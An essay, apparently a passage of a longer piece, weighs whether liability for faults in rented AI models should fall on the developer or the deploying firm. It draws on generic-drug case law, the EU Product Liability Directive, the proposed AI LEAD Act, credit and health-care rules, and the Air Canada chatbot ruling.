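Many people who study AI or campaign about it would excuse a firm that rents its model on much the same ground as the Supreme Court excused the generic drug makers. They think a legal duty belongs to whoever has the power to perform it, which for a flaw in the model is the developer. Unlike the Court, they want the developer held responsible in the firm's place.

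### Who holds this view

The dispute began during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when an early draft from the member states left general-purpose models largely outside the law, on the theory that risk arises only when someone puts a model to a particular use. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a statement against that exemption, signed by dozens of scholars and civil society organisations. The signatories argued that companies building on a model inherit the developer's choices of data and design, and that the developer should not be able to pass on responsibility for those choices with a standard disclaimer. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also wanted obligations on the developers of large models, because its members would otherwise pay for the compliance of technology they had not built. The same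 year, the scholars Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh pointed out that a company in an AI supply chain can usually see only its nearest suppliers and customers, a limit they called the "accountability horizon".

The argument has since extended from regulation to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new law that would make AI companies liable for harm from their models, as other manufacturers are for harm from their products. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act relies on regulators and fines, and gives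 an injured person no claim to damages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a narrower liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In the United States, the Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* calls for accountability to rest "on the AI companies themselves". That phrase does not distinguish the company that trained a model from the company that built a product on it. The distinction mattered little for the chatbots it discussed, which had harmed teenagers, because one company often does both, but it matters a great deal for the CV ranker.

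### A duty the firm cannot perform

Legal duties protect people by changing what companies do. Suppose an authority fines the recruitment-software firm because its ranker marks down applicants with career gaps, a pattern the model learned in training. The firm pays and perhaps adds an instruction to ignore gaps, but the model's weights don't change, and neither do the other products built on them. If the fine puts the firm out of business, its customers will buy another ranker, which may well send its CVs to the same model, leaving applicants with career gaps no better off.

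A firm that cannot modify its model can still rent a different one or take the ranker off the market, and a fine gives it a reason to do either. The argument for placing the duties on whoever controls the model therefore covers fewer duties than its supporters sometimes suppose. It is strong for a duty to remove a fault at its source or to describe the training data. It has no force against the employer's duty to have a competent recruiter oversee the rankings, because that doesn't require access to the weights.

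### The cheapest cost avoider

A more general argument comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if another party is more to blame. A company that has to pay for an accident will prevent it whenever prevention costs less, so the law does the most good by making the party with the lowest prevention costs pay.

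Let F be the cost of correcting a fault in a model, h the harm the fault is likely to cause in one product, and n the number of products built on the model. A developer liable for all the harm will correct the fault if F < n × h, while a software firm liable only for its own product would pay for the correction only if F < h.

Suppose 400 products run on the same model, a fault in the model causes €3,000 of harm a year in each, and the developer could correct it for €500,000. The harm totals €1.2 million a year, so if the developer is liable, the correction pays for itself in five months. If the 400 deploying firms are liable instead, none of them will spend €500,000 to save €3,000 a year. Each could filter its own tool's results for €2,000 a year, but if the filter removes only half the harm, it saves €1,500, so the firm does better to pay damages. The harm then continues even though the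 firms pay for all of it.

In theory the firms could pool their money and pay the developer €1,250 each for the correction. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient result whoever the law made liable. Here bargaining is costly because the firms do not know one another, each would benefit from the correction whether or not it had contributed, and most rent the model on standard terms they did not help write. A company with a dozen employees that asks a large developer to retrain its model is unlikely to hear back from anyone who could do it.

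The developer also knows more. A software firm hears complaints only about its own tool, while the developer can collect complaints from every customer and compare them with its training records and test results.

When customers disagree about what counts as a fault, the software firm may be able to address the problem at lower cost than the developer because it knows what the output is for. For example, a company that checks CVs for fraud wants a model that notices missing years. If the developer trained the model to overlook them, the ranker would improve but the model would be less useful to that company. Under Calabresi's test, the developer is therefore responsible for some problems and the firm for others.

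Developers object that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The usual answer is to hold them liable only for foreseeable harm, and a developer that sells a language model to businesses should expect some of them to use it to read CVs. Pricing is a harder problem. A developer that cannot tell which customers use the model for recruitment and which for translation must either spread the expected damages over every customer's bill, so that translators help pay for the risks of recruitment, or forbid recruitment in its terms of use, so that the software firm loses its supplier. A developer that knew what each customer was doing could charge more for risky uses, which is roughly the result Calabresi wanted.

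### Innovator liability

A law that relieves the deploying firm of duties also has to provide for the person who gets hurt. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, the patients in the metoclopramide case, sued brand-name makers as well as generic ones. Federal appeals courts rejected the claims against the brand-name makers too, in 2009 and 2012, which left neither woman with a drug company to sue over the warning. *Why Courts Should Continue to Reject Innovator Liability Theories* (Behrens and Appel, 2024) includes both rulings in its long list of such refusals.

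Innovator liability, which holds the brand-name maker responsible for the warning on a generic copy, would have helped them. The California Court of Appeal was the first to accept the theory, in *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008). Elizabeth Conte had also taken generic metoclopramide and developed tardive dyskinesia. The court held that Wyeth owed a duty to patients whose doctors foreseeably relied on its product information, even if the pharmacist then dispensed a generic. It ruled for the generic makers because Conte's doctor had not relied on anything they published. Three years later, the Supreme Court gave a different reason for ruling in favor of generic makers.

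Rostron (2011), in *Prescription for Fairness*, defended the court's ruling against Wyeth but thought it wrong to free the generic makers from liability. A generic maker sells the tablets and takes the profit, so he proposed that it pay first and that the brand-name maker pay only if the generic maker could not. Within months, the *Mensing* ruling made that sequence unworkable for most claims over warnings.

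California's Supreme Court confirmed the theory in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). The claimants were two children whose mother had taken a generic version of the asthma drug Brethine while pregnant. Insurance Journal (2017) reported Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's reasoning that because only brand-name makers can strengthen the label, they should owe a duty to everyone who takes the drug, whether brand-name or generic. This argument rests entirely on control, and all seven justices accepted it.

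The court split four to three on whether Novartis could still be liable after it stopped making Brethine in 2001, about six years before the mother took the generic. The majority held that it could, because it could have foreseen that the company that bought the rights would go on using the old label. The argument from control supports this holding much less well, since by 2007 Novartis had no more power over the label than the generic makers had. The Drug and Device Law Blog's *Innovator Liability at 100* (2014), which defence lawyers write and update, lists nine objections from the dissent, including that companies would add warnings about scientifically doubtful risks and that nobody could insure against injuries from a competitor's product.

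Massachusetts went less far in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018). Its highest court allowed a patient who took a generic to sue the brand-name maker only for recklessness, meaning that the company had disregarded an unreasonable risk of death or grave injury. The judges feared that allowing negligence claims would discourage companies from developing new drugs.

Most other courts have refused altogether. Iowa's Supreme Court did so in *Huck v. Wyeth* (2014), saying it would not make brand-name makers "the de facto insurers" of their generic competitors. Alabama's Supreme Court accepted the theory the same year, but the state legislature abolished it within a year. West Virginia's highest court refused in *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), as a federal appeals court had predicted, according to Arnold & Porter's *West Virginia High Court Reaffirms Traditional Limits on Innovator Liability* (2018).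 The West Virginia judges adopted the federal court's reasoning that patients take generics because Congress and the states passed laws to promote them, and that a brand-name maker has no control over those laws.

In 2024, Behrens and Appel counted more than 150 decisions against the theory and found that a patient could clearly sue only in California, for negligence, and in Massachusetts, for recklessness. They are defence lawyers, but the American Law Institute, which drafts summaries of the common law, gave the same figure in a 2024 draft that took no position on the theory. The figure overstates how many states have settled the question, because many of the decisions are federal courts' predictions of how a state's judges would rule. In a single 2020 case, one federal court in Florida made such predictions for 35 jurisdictions. Other federal courts have accepted the theory under the law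 of Vermont, Illinois and Connecticut.

Many of the refusals rest on the feeling that a company should not pay for a product from which somebody else profits. Behrens and Appel point out that brand-name drugs make up about 10 per cent of American prescriptions, but their makers would carry all the liability for warnings. A model developer cannot easily raise this objection. It runs the model itself and charges for each CV that the ranker sends to it, so an applicant who sued the developer would be suing over its own product, not a competitor's.

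### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law on defective products can make the developer liable without a special legal theory. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person who suffers certain kinds of harm from a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive covers software, including software that runs in the cloud, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. According to the explanatory recitals in the Council's copy of the final text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a provider of an AI system under the AI Act should count as a manufacturer.

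The manufacturer of a defective component is liable as well. Components include intangible items and digital services built into a product, so a rented model very probably qualifies, though no court has ruled on this yet. Suppose a firm sells an app that uses a rented model to set insulin doses, and a fault in the model causes an overdose. The patient can claim the full amount from either the firm or the model's developer. If the firm pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer under national law. Neither company can limit its liability to the patient by contract.

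Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a component if it authorises or consents to the component's integration, including its updates. An app firm that builds a rented model into its app therefore controls the model in this sense, even though it cannot modify it. The firm stays liable for faults that appear after the sale, including those introduced by the developer's updates. It also cannot defend itself by showing that it was unaware of a fault, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the firm itself knew. It is unclear whether "accessible" knowledge includes test results that the developer keeps to itself.

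The directive also addresses the complaint that developers cannot foresee every use. A component maker escapes liability if it proves the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the app firm's software converted the patient's blood sugar into the wrong unit before sending it to the model, the developer would have a good defence.

The legislators wrote the directive's protection for small software companies with suppliers in mind. A manufacturer that buys a software component from a small company may agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the component causes harm. In the AI supply chain, the small company is more often the buyer, and the directive has no matching protection for it. The text also does not expressly stop a large developer from putting such a waiver in its standard terms, although a court might read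 the exception for small suppliers as implying that large suppliers may not use these waivers.

None of this helps an applicant whom the CV ranker marks down. The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as equality law, under which the obvious defendant is the employer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will be liable for injuries but not for purely financial loss.

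The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but each member state must write them into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's new law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Five days before that date, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, and must rely on existing national law or sue the state for the delay.

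### The AI LEAD Act

The directive adds the developer as a second defendant, while an American bill, the AI LEAD Act, would in most cases make the developer the defendant instead of the deploying firm. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. The legislation tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since on its *AI LEAD Act* page, though two more senators signed on as sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Colorado already has a law on how developers and deployers share fault.

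Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a person harmed by an AI system could sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a dangerously defective product. The developer would be liable for a dangerously defective product however careful it had been. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so a rejected applicant might have a claim that the EU directive denies her. But a claimant who complains of a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it, and the developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by somebody else's substantial modification.

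Under the bill, a deployer (someone who uses or operates the system) would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, if the developer is a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer on request. The deployer is liable in the developer's place only when the court cannot make the developer pay, for instance because it is insolvent, and the deployer can then try to recover its losses from the developer. This reverses the order in Rostron's scheme for drugs, where the seller pays first and the originator is the backup. The bill also forbids a developer to make its business customers waive their rights under it or to limit its own liability unreasonably by contract, which addresses unequal bargaining power more directly than the EU directive does.

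The bill is least clear about a company in the middle of the chain. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and it defines an AI system broadly enough to include almost any software that makes recommendations by algorithm. The recruitment-software firm coded the ranker, so it is the ranker's developer as well as a deployer of the rented model. The employer could ask the judge to dismiss it from the applicant's lawsuit. The software firm could probably do the same only if the court decided that the defective product was the model, and the two companies are likely to be arguing about whether the fault lay in the model or the ranker.

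## The case for holding the deploying firm responsible

People who want the deploying firm to carry the duties start from the fact that a language model that scores CVs lower for career gaps harms nobody until a company uses it to choose between job applicants. The developer trained a general-purpose model that can also translate manuals and summarise meetings. The recruitment-software firm decided to rank applicants with it, and the employer decided to act on the rankings.

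### Regulating uses instead of models

The governments that tried to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act favoured holding the deploying firm responsible. France, Germany and Italy returned to this view late in the negotiations. In November 2023 they jointly opposed detailed statutory rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead, arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology.

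Some model developers agree. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for rules on specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued similarly in 2024 against a California bill on the largest models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that only the finished application is safe or unsafe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

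A developer that asks for rules on uses is asking legislators to regulate its customers, so its support alone is weak evidence for those rules. But some people who don't sell models have reached a similar conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, because the difference lies in what the sender does with the email.

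One can accept all this and still think that the developer owes its customers information, because "Regulate uses, not models" settles who is responsible to the applicant but not what the developer must tell the software firm.

### What liability makes a firm do

The software firm could have sold a tool that only extracts dates and job titles, but it chose to score people, and it charges for the scores. The employer is usually the only company in the chain that deals with the applicants. A woman ranked 140th because she spent two years caring for a parent will complain to the employer, if at all, since she is unlikely to know which model scored her CV.

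Liability also gives a firm a reason to change supplier, which weakens the economic argument for making the developer pay. In the earlier example of 400 products built on one model, no firm would pay €500,000 to correct a fault that does €3,000 of harm a year in its own product. But if a rival model without the fault costs the same to rent, and switching costs €2,500 in engineering and new tests, a liable firm that switches recovers its money in ten months. If each customer pays the developer €10,000 a year, losing fifty customers would cost it €500,000 a year, as much as the correction, so it has a reason to correct the model even though no court can make it pay. If the firms were not liable, the harm would fall on applicants and no firm would have this reason to switch.

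The mechanism works only if the firm can detect the fault and a rival model lacks it. The second condition may fail more often, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models may end up with the same biases.

Excusing firms for faults they didn't know about would remove their incentive to test. Suppose a model's bias against job applicants with career gaps causes €3,000 of harm a year, a test for it costs €1,000, and switching to another model costs €2,500. If firms are liable only for faults they know about, a firm that tests must then switch or pay €3,000 a year, while a firm that doesn't test owes nothing. It would therefore turn down even a free test. If the firm is liable whether or not it knew, testing and switching cost it €3,500 once and save it €3,000 every year.

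Courts usually ask what a company should have known. Minnesota and Louisiana held generic drug makers to that standard until the Supreme Court excused them, even though the makers had never asked the FDA for a stronger label. Supporters of holding the deploying firm responsible argue that a company that cannot learn enough about a model should not use it for decisions about people. The Supreme Court, however, refused to require generic makers to stop selling their drugs.

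### Lenders must explain a refusal

American credit law already holds lenders responsible in this way. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, a person whom a lender turns down is entitled to the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires that the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender may not just answer that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. If it used a scoring system, it must name the factors that actually lowered the score, such as "length of residence", but it need not explain why they counted.

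In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, issued a circular telling lenders that they owed specific reasons for refusing credit even when they relied on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). In *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), the law firm Greenberg Traurig interpreted this duty as applying even if the lender itself could not identify the reasons accurately. Lawyers writing on JD Supra added that lenders using another company's model had the same duty. A lender that cannot find the reasons cannot send a lawful notice, so in practice it cannot use the model to refuse anyone.

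According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with a 2023 circular on the misuse of its sample refusal forms and a 2024 one on algorithmic scores in hiring. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal left in place. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggested that lenders check their policies against the law itself and expect enforcement and private lawsuits to continue. A lender could now argue that it gave the best reasons it could find, but the wording of Regulation B makes that argument hard to win.

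The credit market also has a supplier that gives its customers what they need to comply. FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders buy, supplies each score with codes for the factors that lowered it most, and lenders can use these codes in their notices. A rented language model comes with no such codes. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that the answer will be plausible but may have no connection with the truth.

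### Banks must understand the models they buy

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the main American guidance on banks' models for fifteen years. It told banks to apply the same principles to models they bought as to their own, to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested the models, and to plan for a vendor withdrawing its support.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledged that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology of a model it buys from a vendor. "Nevertheless," it said, "the principles of model risk management remain applicable." Sound practice still included understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. If a bought model predicts that 3 per cent of a group of borrowers will default and 5 per cent do, the bank can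 raise the estimates for similar borrowers without access to the model's internals. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The bank regulators' guidance is the clearest official statement that a firm's lack of access to a model does not excuse it, but the guidance has little force. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators define "model risk" as adverse financial consequences, so they did not write the guidance to protect people the bank turns down.

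It also leaves out generative AI (models that produce text or images), including rented language models, and agentic AI (systems that act on their own), because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that banks must still manage these tools under the expectations that apply to all their risks, and that the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. A bank that screens loan applications with a rented language model therefore has no specific guidance on validating it, but must still give each refused applicant the reasons for the refusal.

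### Hospitals and tools they did not build

The closest match to the software firm's predicament is a 2024 rule on discrimination in American health care, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule covers health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals, and applies to "patient care decision support tools", from paper flowcharts to AI. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained in a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, that other agencies regulate the tools themselves, while it regulates their use.

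Under 45 CFR 92.210, a hospital must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one that does. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

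The office would judge reasonableness case by case, expecting more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small practice. It would also consider whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had customised the tool or used it as the developer intended. The letter suggests that hospitals ask vendors about inputs and prefer vendors that answer. Supporters of deployer liability hope for this kind of bargaining.

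One of the office's examples is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. A widely used older version raised the result by about 16 per cent for patients recorded as Black, so an estimate of 18 became 21. Patients generally qualify for the American kidney transplant list at 20 or below, so the adjustment could keep a sick patient off it. Hospitals did not write the equation, but they could switch to a newer one without the adjustment. The office also mentions pulse oximeters, which can overstate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. Because hospitals cannot correct the device, the office suggests training staff to look for other signs of respiratory distress.

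The rule is harder to apply to language models. The duties to identify and reduce risks depend on whether a tool uses race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input. A language model that reads doctors' notes has no list of inputs, but the notes nearly always mention age and sex. Read literally, the rule would cover almost every such tool.

The rule in 92.210 is still law. A court vacated other parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025 because they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions are in force. Enforcement is less certain. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online compliance resources had made the department's intentions less clear. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*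 (2026) reports that HHS has since stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin. Section 1557's ban on race discrimination is based on Title VI, so the change could narrow what counts as discrimination by a tool.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the discount afterwards. It also linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

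To win his claim against Air Canada, Jake Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this meant showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false or misleading information, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the tribunal found for him on 14 February 2024 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* gives the award as $812.02 and adds that the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another.

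Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal's finding that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

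The Air Canada case, which lawyers cite often, proves less about rented models than they tend to assume. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and did not try to blame a supplier. The conversation took place the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older kind. The decision does support the point about ignorance, since Air Canada gained nothing by leaving the chatbot's workings unexplained. The airline could have prevented the error by sending questions about fares straight to the correct page, which would not have required changing a model.

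### The small firm that takes the blame

The main objection is that a small firm would take the blame for faults it could not see or fix. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who absorb the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. A firm of a dozen people selling software built on a large developer's model could be blamed in the same way.

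Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, make the case in detail. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. A risk may stay hidden because a supplier keeps what it knows confidential or does not know about the risk either. A risk may also arise only when several companies' products work together. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt expect the knowledge gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers to widen as AI systems begin to act on their own.

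Insurance may not fill the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies left significant gaps in cover. That growth started from a tiny base, because few people used generative AI in 2021. The gaps are a more serious problem for a firm that turns over €2 million a year.

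The best reply to the objection that deployers cannot modify the model comes from product liability law. In 1964, in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company*, California's Supreme Court ruled that a car dealer could be strictly liable for a defect in a new Ford whose brakes had failed, even though the dealer had not designed them. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that the retailer might be the only company the injured buyer could reach, and that it could press the manufacturer to make safer cars. Both reasons apply to the applicant whom the tool ranked 140th, who knows the employer's name but probably not the vendor's. Many American states have since protected innocent retailers when the buyer can sue a solvent manufacturer instead, much as the AI LEAD Act would protect deployers.

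The standard of care also affects how harsh the result is. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts, and Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care. A small firm that tested its ranker sensibly and found no problems would have a good defence under either standard. It would have a much weaker defence under a rule like the lenders', which does not excuse a firm for having tried to comply. The AI Act's requirement to state the ranker's accuracy is closer to the lenders' rule.

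These precedents also place responsibility on the company that deals with the public, which in recruitment is the employer. They support holding the employer accountable for its shortlists more directly than they support placing every duty on the software firm in the middle. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and extend some responsibility to suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge and control. That seems right for risks that appear only in use, since the deploying firm will usually see them first. It offers much less help to a firm whose supplier knows of a fault and doesn't disclose it.

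American hospitals may soon show how well the duty works without help from suppliers. In December 2025 another HHS office proposed to stop requiring developers of certified health software to provide "model cards", summaries of how an AI tool works and what its developer tested. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warned that hospitals would lose that information. The office's final rule, issued in October 2026, cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). A hospital whose vendor no longer has to provide a model card must still make reasonable efforts to learn which of its tools use race as an input.

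## Where the comparison with generic drugs holds and where it fails

A firm that rents its model can cite the generic drug cases to argue, as the makers of generic metoclopramide did, that only another company could have fixed the problem. Anyone who wants to hold the firm responsible can answer that the Supreme Court protected the drug makers because they faced two contradictory laws, and the software firm faces no such conflict.

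### Could the firm comply on its own?

The generic drug makers won *Mensing* because they could not give the warning that state law required on their own without breaking federal law. Taken literally, that test does not apply to the CV ranker, since no other law forbids what the AI Act requires. It is still useful to ask which of its duties the firm could perform without anyone's help.

The firm can largely manage risk itself, because the duty in the European Commission's *Article 9* mostly concerns the system's design, which the firm decides. It can list the ways a ranking might harm applicants, test for them against limits it set beforehand, and redesign the ranker in response. If the model marks down career gaps, the firm can delete employment dates from CVs before the model receives them, though the ranker will then be unable to account for how long anyone has worked.

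If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the firm can keep the ranker off the market, whereas the Supreme Court did not expect Mutual to stop selling its drug. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mensing* ruling, Sotomayor cited an earlier case that described impossibility as state law penalising what federal law requires, and no law requires anyone to sell a CV ranker.

The weak point is the duty to identify "known" risks, because Article 9 does not specify who must know them. If a fault shows up only in the developer's test results, the developer knows about it but the firm does not.

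The firm can choose an accuracy measure, run the tests and print the result in its instructions without the developer's help. It cannot promise that the ranker will perform consistently throughout its life if the developer is free to alter the model behind the API. In this respect the firm resembles a generic drug maker, because its future compliance depends on somebody else's decision. But the majority in *Mensing* relied on the generic makers' dependence on a federal agency's judgement. The firm depends on a supplier, which is an ordinary business risk, and courts do not normally excuse a company because of its supplier's failures.

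To meet its transparency obligations, the firm can write instructions for use without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's help to describe the training data or limitations that only the developer has discovered.

The firm can ask for that help, but the Court and the AI Act treat a failure to ask differently. The Court ruled for the generic makers although they had never written to the FDA. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Commission's current text, as amended in July 2026, expressly includes suppliers of AI models. A software firm that never sought such an agreement would therefore be in breach. Sotomayor wanted a similar rule for generic makers, who would have had to ask for help before arguing that they could not act.

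### A contract is not a federal law

A model developer's terms of use do not override a regulation the way federal law overrides state law. If they did, two companies could cancel a public duty by signing a contract.

The technical barrier is more serious, because no court order can give the firm weights it does not have. But *Bartlett* suggests that a technical barrier alone would not have excused Mutual. Mutual could not redesign sulindac, so its only way to comply was to strengthen its warning, which federal law forbade, according to Justia's summary of *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013). Without that ban, Mutual would have had to strengthen the warning even though it could not redesign the drug. The recruitment firm likewise cannot change the model but is free to warn, so this difference favours holding it responsible.

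One reply on behalf of small firms comes from the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published it in July 2026. According to its findings, developers of the most powerful models routinely use contracts to shift liability to firms with limited ability to test the model or avoid the harm. The bill offers no evidence for this, but the complaint is plausible for a firm of a dozen people on standard terms. The bill would void any clause that made such a firm cover the developer's liability. It would also let an injured person recover full damages from any company whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A court dividing those damages among the companies would consider how much each knew about the model.

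An act of Congress constrained the generic drug makers. When a contract is what stops a firm from modifying an AI model, a legislature can remove the obstacle by declaring the clause unenforceable, so the contract is a poor excuse for the firm and a good target for reform.

### Changing the product and changing the warning

Generic drug makers could change neither their drug nor its warning. People who compare AI firms with them tend not to distinguish between these two limits, although a firm that cannot modify its AI model can still change the warnings it gives.

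| Company | Can it change the product? | Can it strengthen the warning by itself? | What it can learn about the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name drug maker | Major changes need FDA approval | Yes | Its own trials, published research, reports of harm |
| Generic drug maker | No | No | Published research, reports of harm |
| Model developer | Yes | Yes | Training records, its own tests, complaints from all its customers |
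| Recruitment-software firm | The ranker, but not the model | Yes | Its own tests, complaints from its own customers |

On warnings, the software firm is closer to Wyeth than to the generic drug makers that won against Mensing and Demahy. It can add a warning to its instructions immediately, though it may not know what to warn about.

A vague warning would not be enough. Wyeth lost even though Phenergan's label mentioned gangrene. "Rankings may contain errors" would be similarly vague. An employer could act on a specific warning, such as "in our tests, a two-year career gap lowered a CV by eleven places in a hundred, so read CVs with gaps yourself". The firm could write that only after running the test itself or getting the result from the developer.

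Even a good warning protects a job applicant less than it protects a patient, because the doctor who reads a drug label is supposed to act for the patient, while the employer who reads the ranker's instructions wants a shortlist quickly. The applicant never sees those instructions. Equality law gives the employer some reason to take care, but correcting the model would protect applicants whether or not anyone read the instructions.

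The power to warn therefore supports holding the firm responsible for hazards it knows about or could reasonably discover, but not for those only the developer could have known. The Future of Life Institute's bill draws a similar line. Under it, a model may be defective if the developer or another company in the chain knew or should have known of a risk and failed to adequately warn those further down.

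### Knowing what the product contains

A generic drug maker can test its tablets to find out what they contain, and must do so to win approval. But the software firm cannot even confirm which version of the model handled its last call and has to trust the name the API returns.

Knowing a drug's structure can be less of an advantage than it seems. Chemists knew the structure of metoclopramide when the first generic went on sale in 1985, but they couldn't tell from it how many patients would develop tardive dyskinesia, which doctors learned only from patients. Similarly, a developer with all of a model's weights still has to test the model to find out how it treats a career gap.

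Generic makers could use other people's evidence because the active ingredient was already known. By mid-2003 the FDA's reporting system held 87 cases of tardive dyskinesia related to metoclopramide, and those cases were relevant to every company's tablets because the molecule was the same. A published audit of a language model is relevant to a CV ranker only if the ranker runs the version that the auditors tested.

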